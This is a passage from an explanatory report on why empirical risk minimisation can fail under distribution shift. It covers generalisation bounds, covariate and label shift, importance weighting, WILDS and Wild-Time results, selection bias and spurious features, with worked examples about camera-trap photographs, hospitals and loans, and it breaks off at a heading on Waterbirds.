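# Why empirical risk minimisation fails under distribution shift, and why selective prediction needs out-of-distribution detection

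## Empirical risk minimisation and the assumption behind it

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the usual way of training a machine-learning model. Given a set of examples with known answers, an algorithm chooses the candidate model with the lowest average loss, a measure of how badly the model does on those examples. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* points out that least-squares regression and maximum-likelihood estimation are both instances of ERM. Most supervised training of neural networks follows the same pattern.

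The mathematical justification for ERM holds only if the data the model receives in use come from the same probability distribution as its training data. Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a distribution other than the training one, for instance a photograph of a species that no training photograph showed. Some models can abstain, which means leaving the input to a person or a fallback instead of answering.

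### Loss, risk and empirical risk

Suppose a nature reserve wants software that names the animal in each photograph from its automatic cameras. The staff have labelled 10,000 photographs by species. Let x be a photograph, y the correct species, and h a predictor, which is any function from photographs to species names.

A loss function ℓ(h(x), y) measures how bad the prediction h(x) is when the correct answer is y. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Other losses may suit a given user better. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm, where a false alarm costs 2,000 Danish kroner for the call-out and a missed fire costs 3,000,000 kroner, the value of the house. The zero-one loss is adequate for the reserve.

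The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on a stated distribution P:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

Here P covers everything that determines which photographs turn up and how often: which species pass the cameras, in what light, at what distance. Under zero-one loss the risk is simply the error rate over the endless stream of photographs that P would produce. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows P. What the staff can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on their n labelled photographs:

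R̂(h) = (1/n) × [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

ERM picks, from a set H of candidate predictors fixed in advance, the one with the lowest empirical risk:

ĥ = the h in H that minimises R̂(h)

For a neural network, H contains every function that the network can compute under some setting of its weights.

ERM therefore replaces the risk, which we want to minimise but cannot compute, with the empirical risk, which we can. In the late 1960s, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began developing a theory of when this replacement is justified. Its key theorem, stated for bounded losses in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999), is that ERM converges on the best predictor in H if and only if the empirical risk converges to the risk uniformly over H, meaning even for the predictor where the two differ most.

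That demand is reasonable because a search over H can find predictors that fit the training sample through memorisation or luck. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, describe a predictor that memorises the label of every training example and predicts 0 for every other input. Its empirical risk is zero, so ERM may well select it. In their example, where half of all inputs have the label 1, its risk is one half, no better than random guessing. Seldin compares milder cases to choosing an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate take one shot. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen.

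### The guarantee for a finite set of predictors

When H is finite, a short theorem limits how much luck can do. Assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and that the n training examples are i.i.d., meaning that all of them come independently from the one distribution P. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every h in H satisfies

|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

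where |H| is the number of predictors in H. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves it in this two-sided form for binary classifiers, and Seldin proves the one-sided version for any loss between 0 and 1.

For 1,000 candidate predictors, the reserve's 10,000 photographs, and δ = 0.05, the two logarithms are ln 1,000, about 6.91, and ln 40, about 3.69. Their sum is 10.60, which divided by 20,000 gives 0.00053, and the square root of 0.00053 is 0.023. With 95% probability, the error rate of every one of the 1,000 predictors on the labelled photographs is within 2.3 percentage points of its error rate under P. If the predictor with the lowest training error got 3% of the training photographs wrong, its risk is at most 5.3%.

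The margin grows slowly with the size of H. A single predictor, chosen before anyone looked at the data, would have a margin of 1.4 points, and a million predictors would have one of 3.0. Sample size matters more, but the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of photographs, so halving it takes four times as many.

A bound that holds for every predictor also limits how far ERM can fall short of the best choice. If the margin is ε and h* is the best predictor in H, the risk of ĥ is at most R̂(ĥ) + ε. That is at most R̂(h*) + ε, because ĥ has the lowest empirical risk, and R̂(h*) is at most R(h*) + ε. The risk of ĥ is therefore at most 2ε above that of h*, as lecture notes from the University of Washington conclude. For the reserve, 2ε is 4.6 points.

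These figures are pessimistic for a good classifier. An average of zeros and ones fluctuates most when the error rate is near one half, and a bound that must hold for every predictor has to allow for predictors with error rates near that, as Vapnik remarked of such bounds. Under the stronger assumption that some predictor in H is never wrong, Zhao shows that any predictor with no training errors has a risk of at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n, which is 0.1% for the reserve.

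### Where the proof uses each half of "i.i.d."

The proof has three steps, and "independent" and "identically distributed" do separate work in it.

For a predictor h fixed before the sample is drawn, the losses on the 10,000 photographs are 10,000 random numbers between 0 and 1. Because every photograph comes from P, each loss has expected value R(h), and so does their average, the empirical risk. This step uses the assumption that the photographs are identically distributed.

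Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the average strays far from its expected value. For n independent numbers between 0 and 1, the probability of a gap of ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). The bound relies only on independence, which lets high and low losses cancel. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) states the inequality with the same exponent for independent variables that need not share a distribution.

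The last step extends the result from one predictor to all of H, and it needs neither property. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With 1,000 predictors, the chance that any of them has a misleading empirical risk is therefore at most 2,000 exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the 2.3 points.

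Suppose the photographs are identically distributed but not independent. The reserve's cameras fire in bursts, and the 10,000 photographs are 100 bursts of 100 nearly identical frames. Each frame still follows P, so the expected empirical risk still equals the true risk. But a predictor that gets one frame of a burst wrong gets nearly all of them wrong, so the sample carries about as much information as 100 independent photographs. With n = 100 in the formula, the margin grows from 2.3 points to 23. Seldin notes that without independence the empirical error may converge more slowly than the theorems state, or not at all.

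Hoeffding's inequality applies unchanged when the examples are independent but come from different distributions. If half of the photographs come from forest cameras, where a predictor errs 2% of the time, and half from river cameras, where it errs 10% of the time, the average loss settles close to 6%. This is a precise estimate of the error on an even mixture of forest and river photographs, but it is four percentage points too low for a ranger who looks only at the river. More photographs in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

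*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) proves a related theorem that assumes only that the losses are independent. It defines the expected risk as the expected value of the empirical risk, so a common distribution is needed only when someone uses the result to predict the loss on a new photograph.

### A guarantee about the training distribution only

Both quantities in the theorem, R̂(h) and R(h), refer to P. The theorem does not involve the distribution of the photographs the software will process next year. Predicting the error on those photographs requires the further assumption that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. Seldin lists this assumption separately from the assumption that the sample is i.i.d.

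If this premise is false, a predictor chosen by ERM can be wrong on every new input. Suppose the reserve's cameras work only by day, and H contains two predictors that agree on every daytime photograph. At night, one is always right and the other always wrong. Since P contains no night photographs, the two have the same empirical risk and the same risk, so ERM provides no basis for choosing between them. A sample of ten million photographs would shrink the margin to less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the two predictors would still be tied. Once the reserve installs night cameras, the error rate on the new pictures is 0% or 100%, depending on which predictor was chosen.

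The theorem does not cover data from a changed distribution, so it does not prove that a model must fail on such data. A model may still do well for reasons unrelated to the theorem, and whether it does has to be tested by experiment. Seldin gives the example of a language model that learns from *The Wall Street Journal* and then has to process tweets. People read both without trouble, but the model's accuracy can change dramatically.

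Sometimes acting on a model's predictions changes the distribution. In another of Seldin's examples, past traffic can predict congestion on a network link, but the prediction no longer holds if operators reroute traffic because of it. No sample collected before the rerouting could have had the distribution that followed it.

Practitioners know that the premise is fragile. *Lecture 16* (2022) of CS 182, a deep-learning course at Berkeley, states that almost all supervised learning methods assume matching training and test distributions, and notes that the researcher Zoubin Ghahramani once called this assumption "the big lie of machine learning". Researchers keep the assumption because the mathematics relies on it and because past data cannot justify any prediction without some link to future data.

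### Training error, held-out error and error in use

The word "error" can refer to three different measurements of the same model, and arguments about better training often slide from one to another.

Training error is the empirical risk on the photographs that ERM used to choose the model. It underestimates the risk because ERM chose the model for its fit to those same photographs. It also tends to be uninformative for large networks. Zhao observes that many networks in practical use have far more parameters than training examples and can fit arbitrary labels, so they can easily reach a training error near zero whether or not they have learned anything useful.

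The finite-class bound applies to a network in principle, because a computer stores each parameter in a limited number of bits. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that 64-bit numbers turn an infinite class into a finite one, but ln|H| is then about 44 for every parameter. With 10,000 photographs, the margin passes 100 percentage points at 451 parameters, so the bound no longer limits how far the true error can be from the training error. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the count of predictors with the VC dimension, a measure of how many labellings of a sample the class can produce, which also covers infinite classes. Zhao judges that these worst-case bounds, too, are often uninformative for modern networks, even though the networks do well on natural data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* gives a bound with ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln|H|, where P(h) is a weight that each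 predictor receives before the data arrive. A network with a high prior weight can then have a narrow margin even in an enormous class. Researchers still debate how to explain the success of large networks, but all of these bounds concern error on the distribution that produced the training data.

Held-out error avoids the difficulty. The staff set aside a random sample of the labelled photographs, train on the rest, and measure the error on the sample. The held-out photographs are in-distribution (ID), meaning they come from the training distribution, and they were not used to choose the model. The model therefore counts as a single predictor fixed in advance, however many parameters it has, so 10,000 held-out photographs give the margin of 1.4 points.

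The advantage lasts only while the held-out photographs play no part in choosing the model. If the staff train 1,000 models and keep the one with the best held-out score, they have run ERM again, with the 1,000 models as H and the held-out set as the sample, and the margin is back at 2.3 points. Seldin notes that finite classes mostly arise this way in practice, and warns that calling data a test set does not make estimates from it unbiased, since that depends on how people use the data.

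Because training error is easy to reduce, "better training" nearly always means lower held-out ID error. Vapnik's early paper already compared methods this way. On a postal database of handwritten and printed digits, with 9,709 training and 2,007 test examples, a five-layer network trained by plain ERM had a prediction error of 5.1%, and methods that also controlled model capacity reduced it to 3.3%. Human readers had an error rate of about 2.5%. The field has since organised itself around this practice. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes it as allowing anything on the training set and ranking models on the test set, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that researchers now justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best existing score on a relevant benchmark.

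Error in use is the risk on the distribution the model is applied to after release. It equals the ID risk if that distribution is still P. Otherwise, a held-out score can estimate the ID risk accurately and still differ from the error in use. This is partly because of the random split. Shuffling the photographs before dividing them makes the two parts alike, which removes bias from the estimate but also removes any difference between early and late photographs that might have revealed a change. Seldin generally recommends shuffling, but for data with a meaningful order, such as product reviews over time, recommends training on the earlier data and validating on the later data, so that the score includes some of the drift. The reserve could likewise train on earlier seasons and validate on later ones. For a camera site that nobody has photographed yet, it would have to take and label new pictures.

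## How domain transition, temporal drift and selection bias break the assumption

Whether the reserve's old photographs are useful at a new camera site depends on how that site differs from the old ones. Fog may be more common there, or deer may be rarer. These changes affect different parts of the distribution P and require different remedies.

### Which part of the distribution changes

P is a joint distribution over photographs x and species y. Probability theory offers two ways of splitting it into factors:

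P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

In the product P(x) P(y|x), P(x) is the frequency of a kind of photograph, and P(y|x) is the probability that such a photograph shows species y. In the product P(y) P(x|y), P(y) is the frequency of the species, and P(x|y) describes what photographs of it look like. The two products are always equal, so the choice between them matters only when the distribution changes.

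Let Q be the distribution of the data the software receives in use. Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, fog becomes more common, but a given picture still shows the same animal. Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same, as when the deer population halves but deer look the same. Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), as when the staff start to record hybrid cats as domestic cats instead of wildcats. Semantic shift is the appearance of a class that had probability zero under P, as when the first raccoon dog reaches the reserve.

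*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, links the choice of factors to causation. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when x causes y, and label shift is natural when y causes x, as when a disease causes symptoms.

The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines both concept shift and semantic shift as any change in P(y|x). This report separates them because they need different fixes. Relabelling the old cat photographs would fix the hybrid problem, but relabelling old photographs can't help with the raccoon dog, because every answer the model can give is wrong.

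### A new scanner and sicker patients

Real changes often don't fit any of these definitions neatly. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner in the same month that it starts admitting sicker patients. Let x be a scan, and let y indicate whether the patient has a certain disease.

Suppose two hospitals differ only in the share of their patients who are ill. At both, a shadow appears on the scans of 40% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If 5.5% of patients at the first hospital are ill, 19% of those with a shadow have the disease. If 15.8% are ill at the second, the figure is 43%. Differences of this size between hospitals do occur. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) compared four collections of intensive-care records from Europe and the United States, and found that the share of eligible stays that ended in death ranged from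 5.5% to 15.8%.

The arrival of sicker patients is a pure label shift, because P(x|y) is still 40% for the ill and 10% for the healthy. But P(y|x) has risen from 19% to 43%, so the change also meets the definition of concept shift, even though doctors haven't changed what counts as ill. The categories overlap in a different way when a scan settles the diagnosis with certainty. P(y|x) is then 0 or 1 whatever the prevalence, so, as Dive into Deep Learning points out, a label shift also satisfies the covariate-shift assumption.

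The new scanner changes P(x|y). If its images have a grain that no old image had, the old data contain no information about P(y|x) for them, and calling the change a covariate shift assumes that a shadow means the same thing in a grainy image. That assumption fails if the new scanner also produces more shadows on healthy lungs. When the scanner and the prevalence both change, neither P(y|x) nor P(x|y) is constant, so correcting for only the prevalence or only the look of the images gives wrong results.

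Unlabelled scans cannot show which case holds. In the textbook's extreme example, the pictures stay the same but everything once labelled a cat is now labelled a dog, and vice versa, so the pictures alone could not reveal the change. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, likewise state that their assumption of a constant P(y|x) cannot be tested directly with the data their method uses, which include no labels from the new population. Calling a change a covariate shift therefore involves an assumption about its cause, and checking that assumption requires some labels from the new setting.

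### Reweighting old examples

If the ratio between Q and P is known, old examples can yield the risk under the new distribution. Written as a sum over all pairs (x, y), the derivation takes one line:

R_Q(h) = Σ Q(x, y) ℓ(h(x), y) = Σ P(x, y) × [Q(x, y) / P(x, y)] × ℓ(h(x), y) = E_P[(Q/P) × ℓ]

The average of the weighted losses over a training sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the risk under Q (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*). Choosing the predictor that minimises this average is called importance weighting.

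The predictor in the earlier example is wrong on 2% of forest photographs and 10% of river photographs, and the sample has equal numbers of each. A ranger whose own photographs are 10% forest and 90% river should weight each forest photograph in the sample by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each river photograph by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted error is 0.5 × 0.2 × 2% + 0.5 × 1.8 × 10% = 9.2%, which is the ranger's true error rate, whereas the unweighted average was 6%.

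Under covariate shift, P(y|x) cancels and the weight is Q(x)/P(x), which can be estimated without new labels. Dive into Deep Learning describes the usual method, which is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using equal numbers of each, and take the odds it gives that an input is new as the weight.

Under label shift the weight is Q(y)/P(y), so only one number per class is needed. Suppose a model answers "deer" for 90% of deer photographs and 20% of boar photographs, and this year it answers "deer" for 48% of all photographs. If d is the new share of deer, then 0.9d + 0.2(1 − d) = 0.48, so d is 40%. The calculation assumes that deer and boar look as they did before and that no third species has arrived.

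All of this requires the support of Q, the set of pairs that can occur under Q, to lie inside the support of P. Where P(x, y) is zero but Q(x, y) is not, the weight would have to be infinite, and there is no training example to apply it to. If 30% of next year's photographs come from new night cameras, and every old photograph was taken in daytime, the correct weights on the old photographs average 0.7 instead of 1, because the other 0.3 belongs to night photographs that are missing from the old data.

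Having only a few examples of some inputs causes a milder version of the same problem. In the ranger's case, the weighted estimate from 10,000 photographs is about as precise as an unweighted estimate from 6,100. If only 1% of the old photographs had come from the river, each of those would need a weight of 90, and the estimate would be about as precise as an unweighted one from 120. The textbook recommends capping large weights, which reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias.

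### How far the risk can move

Even without the weights, there is a limit on how much a shift can change the risk. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. For any loss between 0 and 1,

|R_P(h) − R_Q(h)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

To see why, we can write R_Q(h) − R_P(h) as the sum of (Q − P) × ℓ over all pairs. Neither dropping the pairs where Q is smaller than P nor setting the loss to 1 on the remaining pairs can lower the sum. The sum then equals Q(A) − P(A), where A is the set of pairs more probable under Q than under P. This difference is the total variation distance. Swapping P and Q gives the same bound on R_P(h) − R_Q(h).

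If 30% of next year's photographs come from night cameras and the daytime photographs do not change, the distance is 0.30. The bound then limits a model with 3% error by day to at most 33% error next year. The actual error would be 0.7 × 3% + 30% = 32.1% if the model got every night photograph wrong, and 2.1% if it got them all right.

For images, the bound is usually too loose to help. If an example is equally likely to come from P or Q, the best possible guesser identifies its source with probability (1 + TV)/2. So if the staff can recognise pictures from the new site by their background 98% of the time, TV is at least 0.96 and the bound allows almost any error rate, even though the background may have no bearing on the species.

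A large distance between distributions makes failure possible but not certain. Tamang and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that a model trained by ERM will perform poorly on out-of-distribution data. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with real shifts on which standard models lose accuracy. They set aside several others on which the shift caused no large drop, including driving images from different locations and product reviews from different years. Because they chose the ten for their large drops, the WILDS results show that real shifts can greatly reduce accuracy, but not how often they do.

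### When ERM survives covariate shift

Under covariate shift, unweighted ERM can still find the best predictor. Let f* be the rule that names the most probable species for every photograph. No rule has a lower error probability on any single photograph, so no rule has a lower risk under any distribution of photographs, provided that P(y|x) stays the same. If the set H of candidate predictors contains f*, then f* minimises the risk under both the training distribution and the shifted one.

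What remains is the error from having a finite sample. For a photograph x, let e(x) be the extra probability of a mistake when the reserve uses the trained predictor instead of f*. It is never negative. If no weight Q(x)/P(x) exceeds a number B, then

E_Q[e] = E_P[(Q/P) × e] ≤ B × E_P[e]

The finite-class guarantee limited E_P[e] to 4.6 percentage points for 10,000 photographs and 1,000 predictors. For the ranger, B is 1.8, so the trained predictor is at most 8.3 points worse than the best possible rule on the ranger's own mix. For any finite B, this bound approaches zero as the number of photographs grows. In this situation, weights mainly add noise.

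The argument fails if H does not contain f*. Suppose that hares appear only in dark and bright photographs, badgers appear only in medium light, and the model can only place one cut on the brightness scale, with one species on each side. In the training data, 45% of photographs are dark, 45% medium and 10% bright. ERM labels the dark ones hares and everything else badgers, for an error of 10%. At a sunnier site with 10% dark, 45% medium and 45% bright, that rule is wrong 45% of the time. The opposite rule, with hares on the bright side and badgers elsewhere, is wrong only 10% of the time. Every kind of photograph occurred in training and P(y|x) never changed, but a restricted model must make errors somewhere, and ERM puts them where training examples were rare. Importance weighting would select the better rule.

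It also fails if the training distribution does not cover the test distribution's support, as with the two predictors that agreed on every daytime photograph and differed on every one taken at night. This is the more common problem for large neural networks. H is so rich that some setting of the weights comes close to f*, but many other settings fit the training data equally well and disagree elsewhere.

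### Domain transition

In a domain transition, a model is used in a place that contributed no training data. Camelyon17, one of the WILDS datasets, tests this for detecting breast cancer in lymph nodes. It has about 450,000 small image patches cut from 50 microscope slides, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands. The task is to predict whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue. Pathologists had outlined the tumours, so the label means the same thing at every hospital. But laboratories stain tissue differently, and earlier work identified staining as the main source of variation between the hospitals.

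Koh and colleagues trained a standard image network on patches from three hospitals and used a fourth hospital to decide when to stop training. They tested on a fifth, chosen because its patches looked the most distinctive, and repeated this with ten random initialisations. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues trained the same architecture but chose the final model by its score on the three training hospitals alone, as someone without labels from other hospitals would have to do.

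| Accuracy on | Original baseline | 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out patches from the training hospitals | 93.2% | 96.6% |
| Fourth hospital | 84.9% | 78.7% |
| Fifth hospital | 70.3% | 67.3% |

Every group of patches was half tumour and half normal, so random guessing would be 50% accurate, and a change in P(y) cannot explain the drop. The rerun scored higher on familiar hospitals and lower on both new ones, but a single run is weak evidence here because accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across the ten original runs, which differed only in random seed.

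The gap between 93.2% and 70.3% probably overstates the effect of the new hospital. The held-out patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so they resemble the training patches more closely than a new patient's would. The fifth hospital's slides might also be harder for any model to read. To check this, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Adding a slide to the training set does not change how hard the other nine are to read, so at least 12 points of the loss come from the shift. The network is therefore flexible enough to do much better at the fifth hospital, but nothing in ERM on the other hospitals' data favoured such a solution.

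WILDS includes a dataset much like the reserve's, with about 203,000 photographs of 182 animal species from 323 camera traps. The standard model scored 47.0 out of 100 on new photographs from familiar cameras and 31.0 on photographs from unfamiliar ones, using a measure that gives every species equal weight. The cameras were split into training and test sets at random, so the unfamiliar ones should be no harder on average.

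A shift can also harm a model without lowering its score. Rockenschaub and colleagues trained models to predict death, kidney injury and sepsis on one of their four collections, which together cover 334,812 intensive-care stays, and tested them on the others. They used the AUROC, here the chance that a model ranks a random patient who goes on to have the condition above a random patient who does not. The largest loss was 0.21, for a kidney-injury model moved from Dutch to American records. A sepsis model trained on eICU, a collection from many American hospitals, had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC, another American collection. But a model trained on MIMIC reached 0.824 there, which is 0.055 higher. MIMIC's patients were easier to rank, so the eICU model's score rose despite the loss from the shift.

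One likely mechanism is that hospitals differ in their routines as well as their patients. If doctors at one hospital order certain tests whenever they suspect an infection, a model can predict sepsis from the fact that they ordered the tests. The association disappears at a hospital with different routines.

### Temporal drift

The data distribution changes over time even when a model is used in the same setting. In a well-known early case, a model that estimated the incidence of flu from internet searches performed remarkably well in 2008, but by 2013 it was predicting twice the true incidence.

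*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) mentions that case and presents five datasets whose data change gradually over the years. One has 33,431 portraits from American high-school yearbooks, labelled by the student's gender. The model trains on portraits from 1930 to 1969 and classifies later ones. The others contain satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and the titles of about two million research preprints. For each dataset, the paper compares the model's score on later years with its score on held-out examples from the training period. The average drop was 20%. None of the 13 training methods tested, including ERM, closed the gap. As with WILDS, a dataset was included only if the drop was substantial, so 20% is not an estimate for a typical application.

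The datasets contain different kinds of drift. New buildings and roads in satellite images are mostly a change in P(x). The preprint titles include a change in P(y|x). For example, a title about attacks on neural networks once suggested a computer security paper, but later increasingly suggested a machine learning paper. The headline dataset keeps only the 11 news categories that appear in every year, which rules out semantic shift.

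The type of shift in the yearbook portraits depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole portrait, this is covariate shift, because hairstyles and clothes have changed while the relation between portrait and label (boy or girl) hardly has. For a model that relies on hair length alone, the relation between input and label has changed, because long hair became common among boys.

With some labels from the new period, importance weighting can separate drift in the inputs from drift in the relation. Let w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), and split the change in risk in two:

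R_Q − R_P = (E_P[w × ℓ] − R_P) + (R_Q − E_P[w × ℓ])

E_P[w × ℓ] is the risk the model would have if the distribution of inputs had changed but P(y|x) had not. Suppose the reserve's model had an error of 3% last year and has an error of 8% on a labelled sample of this year's photographs. If the staff reweight last year's photographs to match this year's mix of sites and weather and get an error of 5%, then two percentage points of the increase come from the change in inputs and three from the change in P(y|x). This split depends on accurate weights, and it fails if this year's photographs include kinds that last year's did not.

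A recent measurement suggests how large the change in the relation can be. Vadlamani and colleagues applied a model of 2011 hourly rentals at Capital Bikeshare, a bicycle-hire scheme in Washington, D.C., to data from 2012. They then used a small number of labelled 2012 records to fit a simple correction based on the calendar and the weather. With 50 records, the variance of the model's errors fell to 61% of its former value, and with 500 it fell to 41%. If the number of rentals for a given time of year and weather had stayed the same, an accurate 2011 model would have needed little correction of this kind. Part of the gain may come from fixing flaws that the model already had in 2011, so the result is evidence of concept shift but not a clean estimate of its size.

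### Selection bias

The training distribution can also differ from the distribution in use because of how examples entered the dataset. Let s = 1 mean that an example was selected. By Bayes' rule,

P(x, y | s = 1) = P(s = 1 | x, y) × P(x, y) / P(s = 1)

ERM minimises risk under the distribution on the left. Dividing both sides by the selected distribution of x gives the relation that a model learns from such data:

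P(y | x, s = 1) = P(y | x) × P(s = 1 | x, y) / P(s = 1 | x)

If selection depends only on x, the fraction equals 1 and the result is a covariate shift. Liu and colleagues define selection bias as this case. If selection also depends on y, or on an unrecorded variable related to y, the learned relation between x and y is wrong.

Suppose 30% of a bank's loan applicants would default if given a loan. A loan officer accepts 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default. Of every 100 applicants, the bank lends to 56 who will repay and 6 who will default, so the default rate in its records is 6/62, or 9.7%. A model that predicts repayment for everyone has an error rate of 9.7% on the bank's records and 30% on all applicants.

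As with the forest and river photographs, more data of the same kind does not help. Going from 10,000 applicants to a million shrinks the 95% margin of error around the 9.7% estimate from about 0.7 percentage points to less than 0.1, but the estimate is still 20 points too low. Weighting repayers by 0.62/0.8 and defaulters by 0.62/0.2 would restore the true rate of 30%, but the bank cannot compute these weights without knowing how many of the applicants it turned away would have defaulted. The records are unbiased only for predicting defaults among future applicants whom the same officer approves.

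The effect of this bias on a model depends on how the officer decides. Suppose the officer accepts everyone with a high income and no one else, and that 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters have a high income. The acceptance rates and the recorded default rate of 9.7% are the same as before, but 9.7% is now the correct rate for high-income applicants. Among low-income applicants, 24 of every 38 would default, or 63%, but the records contain no low-income applicants, so no weighting can recover that figure. If the officer instead relies on an impression from the interview that never enters the file, the records cover all incomes, but the recorded default rate is too low at every income level.

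In the 1970s the economist James Heckman analysed selection bias in surveys that recorded wages only for women in paid work. A woman takes a job if the wage offered exceeds the lowest she would accept, so the wage itself influenced whether she appeared in the data. Women with little schooling who worked tended to have had unusually good offers, so a regression on the recorded wages could understate how much education raises wages. Heckman modelled the decision to work alongside the wage and added a correction term to the regression. This correction depends on assumptions about the unrecorded causes of both the decision and the wage.

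Dive into Deep Learning describes a more recent failure at a start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients but found it hard to get blood from healthy men of the same age, so it collected donations from university students. Healthy older men, the group it was most important for the test to identify as healthy, had almost no chance of entering the dataset. A classifier could separate the patients from the students almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, without detecting the disease.

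Machine-learning researchers use the term selective labels for outcomes that become visible only after an earlier decision, as with loans. Ulichney and Coston study how to estimate a model's risk when selective labels and a covariate shift occur together. If selection depends only on recorded features, and every kind of case has some chance of selection, two weights multiply:

R_Q(h) = E_P[ Q(x)/P(x) × s/P(s = 1 | x) × ℓ(h(x), y) ]

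The ratio Q(x)/P(x) adjusts the estimate to the new population. The factor s/P(s = 1 | x) restricts the estimate to examples with an observed outcome and gives more weight to those whose outcome was unlikely to be observed.

They tested a more stable version of this estimator on eICU, with a model trained at one hospital and intended for three others whose patients differed in age or ethnicity. The model predicted abnormal laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. For a blood marker of heart strain, the error on the original hospital's records and an estimate that corrected only for selective testing were both significantly lower than the combined estimate at two of the three new hospitals. Nobody knows the true error there, because the remaining patients never had the test. In a parallel experiment with simulated outcomes, where the true error was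 known, the combined estimate had the least bias at all three hospitals.

In further simulations, an unrecorded variable influenced both the testing and the outcome, as the loan officer's impression does. Every estimator became more biased as that influence grew.

A bank can avoid the problem by lending to a random 5% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Every kind of applicant then has a known chance of entering the records, and giving these loans a weight of 20 corrects the bias. In the example, 63% of these loans would end in default.

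## Why minimising average loss favours majority patterns

Selection bias can remove a group from the training data altogether, as it did with the bank's low-income applicants. A model can also perform poorly on a group that makes up only a small part of the data, because ERM minimises the average loss and a small group contributes little to that average.

### Group shares act as weights

Divide the population into m groups. Let π_g be the share of group g and R_g(h) the risk of a predictor h within that group. The overall risk is a weighted sum of the group risks:

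R(h) = π₁R₁(h) + π₂R₂(h) + … + π_mR_m(h)

If two groups have shares of 95% and 5%, one extra percentage point of error in the large group adds 0.95 points to the risk, while one extra point in the small group adds 0.05, a nineteenth as much. A predictor that does one point better on the majority and 18 points worse on the minority than another predictor therefore has the lower average risk, and with enough data ERM will select it.

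The weights matter when no single predictor is best for every group and lowering the error in one group raises it in another. A common cause is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not in every setting where people use the model.

### A background that is right 95% of the time

Suppose the reserve wants to tell otters from pine martens, which are equally common in its photographs. In 95% of the photographs, the background matches the species, with water behind otters and trees behind martens. The animal's shape identifies the species in only 92%, because many animals are blurred or half hidden. Suppose also that shape is equally reliable whether or not the background matches.

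| Rule | Error where the background fits (95%) | Error where it misleads (5%) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the background | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Go by the shape | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Choosing between these two rules, ERM picks the background, although that rule gets every marten by the river wrong.

It might seem that a cleverer predictor could combine the two cues and avoid this. The best possible one is f*, the rule that always names the most probable species, which is also known as the Bayes-optimal predictor. When the cues agree, it follows both. Now take a photograph with water in the background and an animal shaped like a marten. If the cues are independent given the species, the two explanations have these relative probabilities:

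otter: 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.076
marten: 0.05 × 0.92 = 0.046

The animal is an otter with probability 0.076/0.122, or 62%. The optimal predictor therefore outputs "otter", as it does for every photograph with water in it. Its outputs match those of the background rule, so it is also wrong on every photograph where the background is misleading.

Collecting more photographs would not fix this. It would only make the estimate of the 62% more precise and ERM's selection of the background rule more certain. The failure comes from the objective, which is to minimise average error on the reserve's current mix of photographs.

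The optimal predictor ignores the shape completely only because the example treats every shape as equally clear. Suppose instead that shape is 99% reliable in the half of the photographs where it is clear and 85% reliable in the other half, which still averages 92%. The background favours its species by 19 to 1, which is weaker evidence than a clear shape (99 to 1) but stronger than an unclear one (5.7 to 1). The optimal predictor therefore follows the shape when it is clear and the background otherwise. Its error is 3% on average and 50.5% where the background misleads.

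At a new site where the background indicates the correct species only half the time, the background rule has an error of 50%, while the shape rule's error remains 8%. The probability that a marten-shaped animal in front of water is an otter falls from 62% to 8%. P(y|x) has changed, so the earlier result that ERM can still work under covariate shift does not apply.

### Waterbirds

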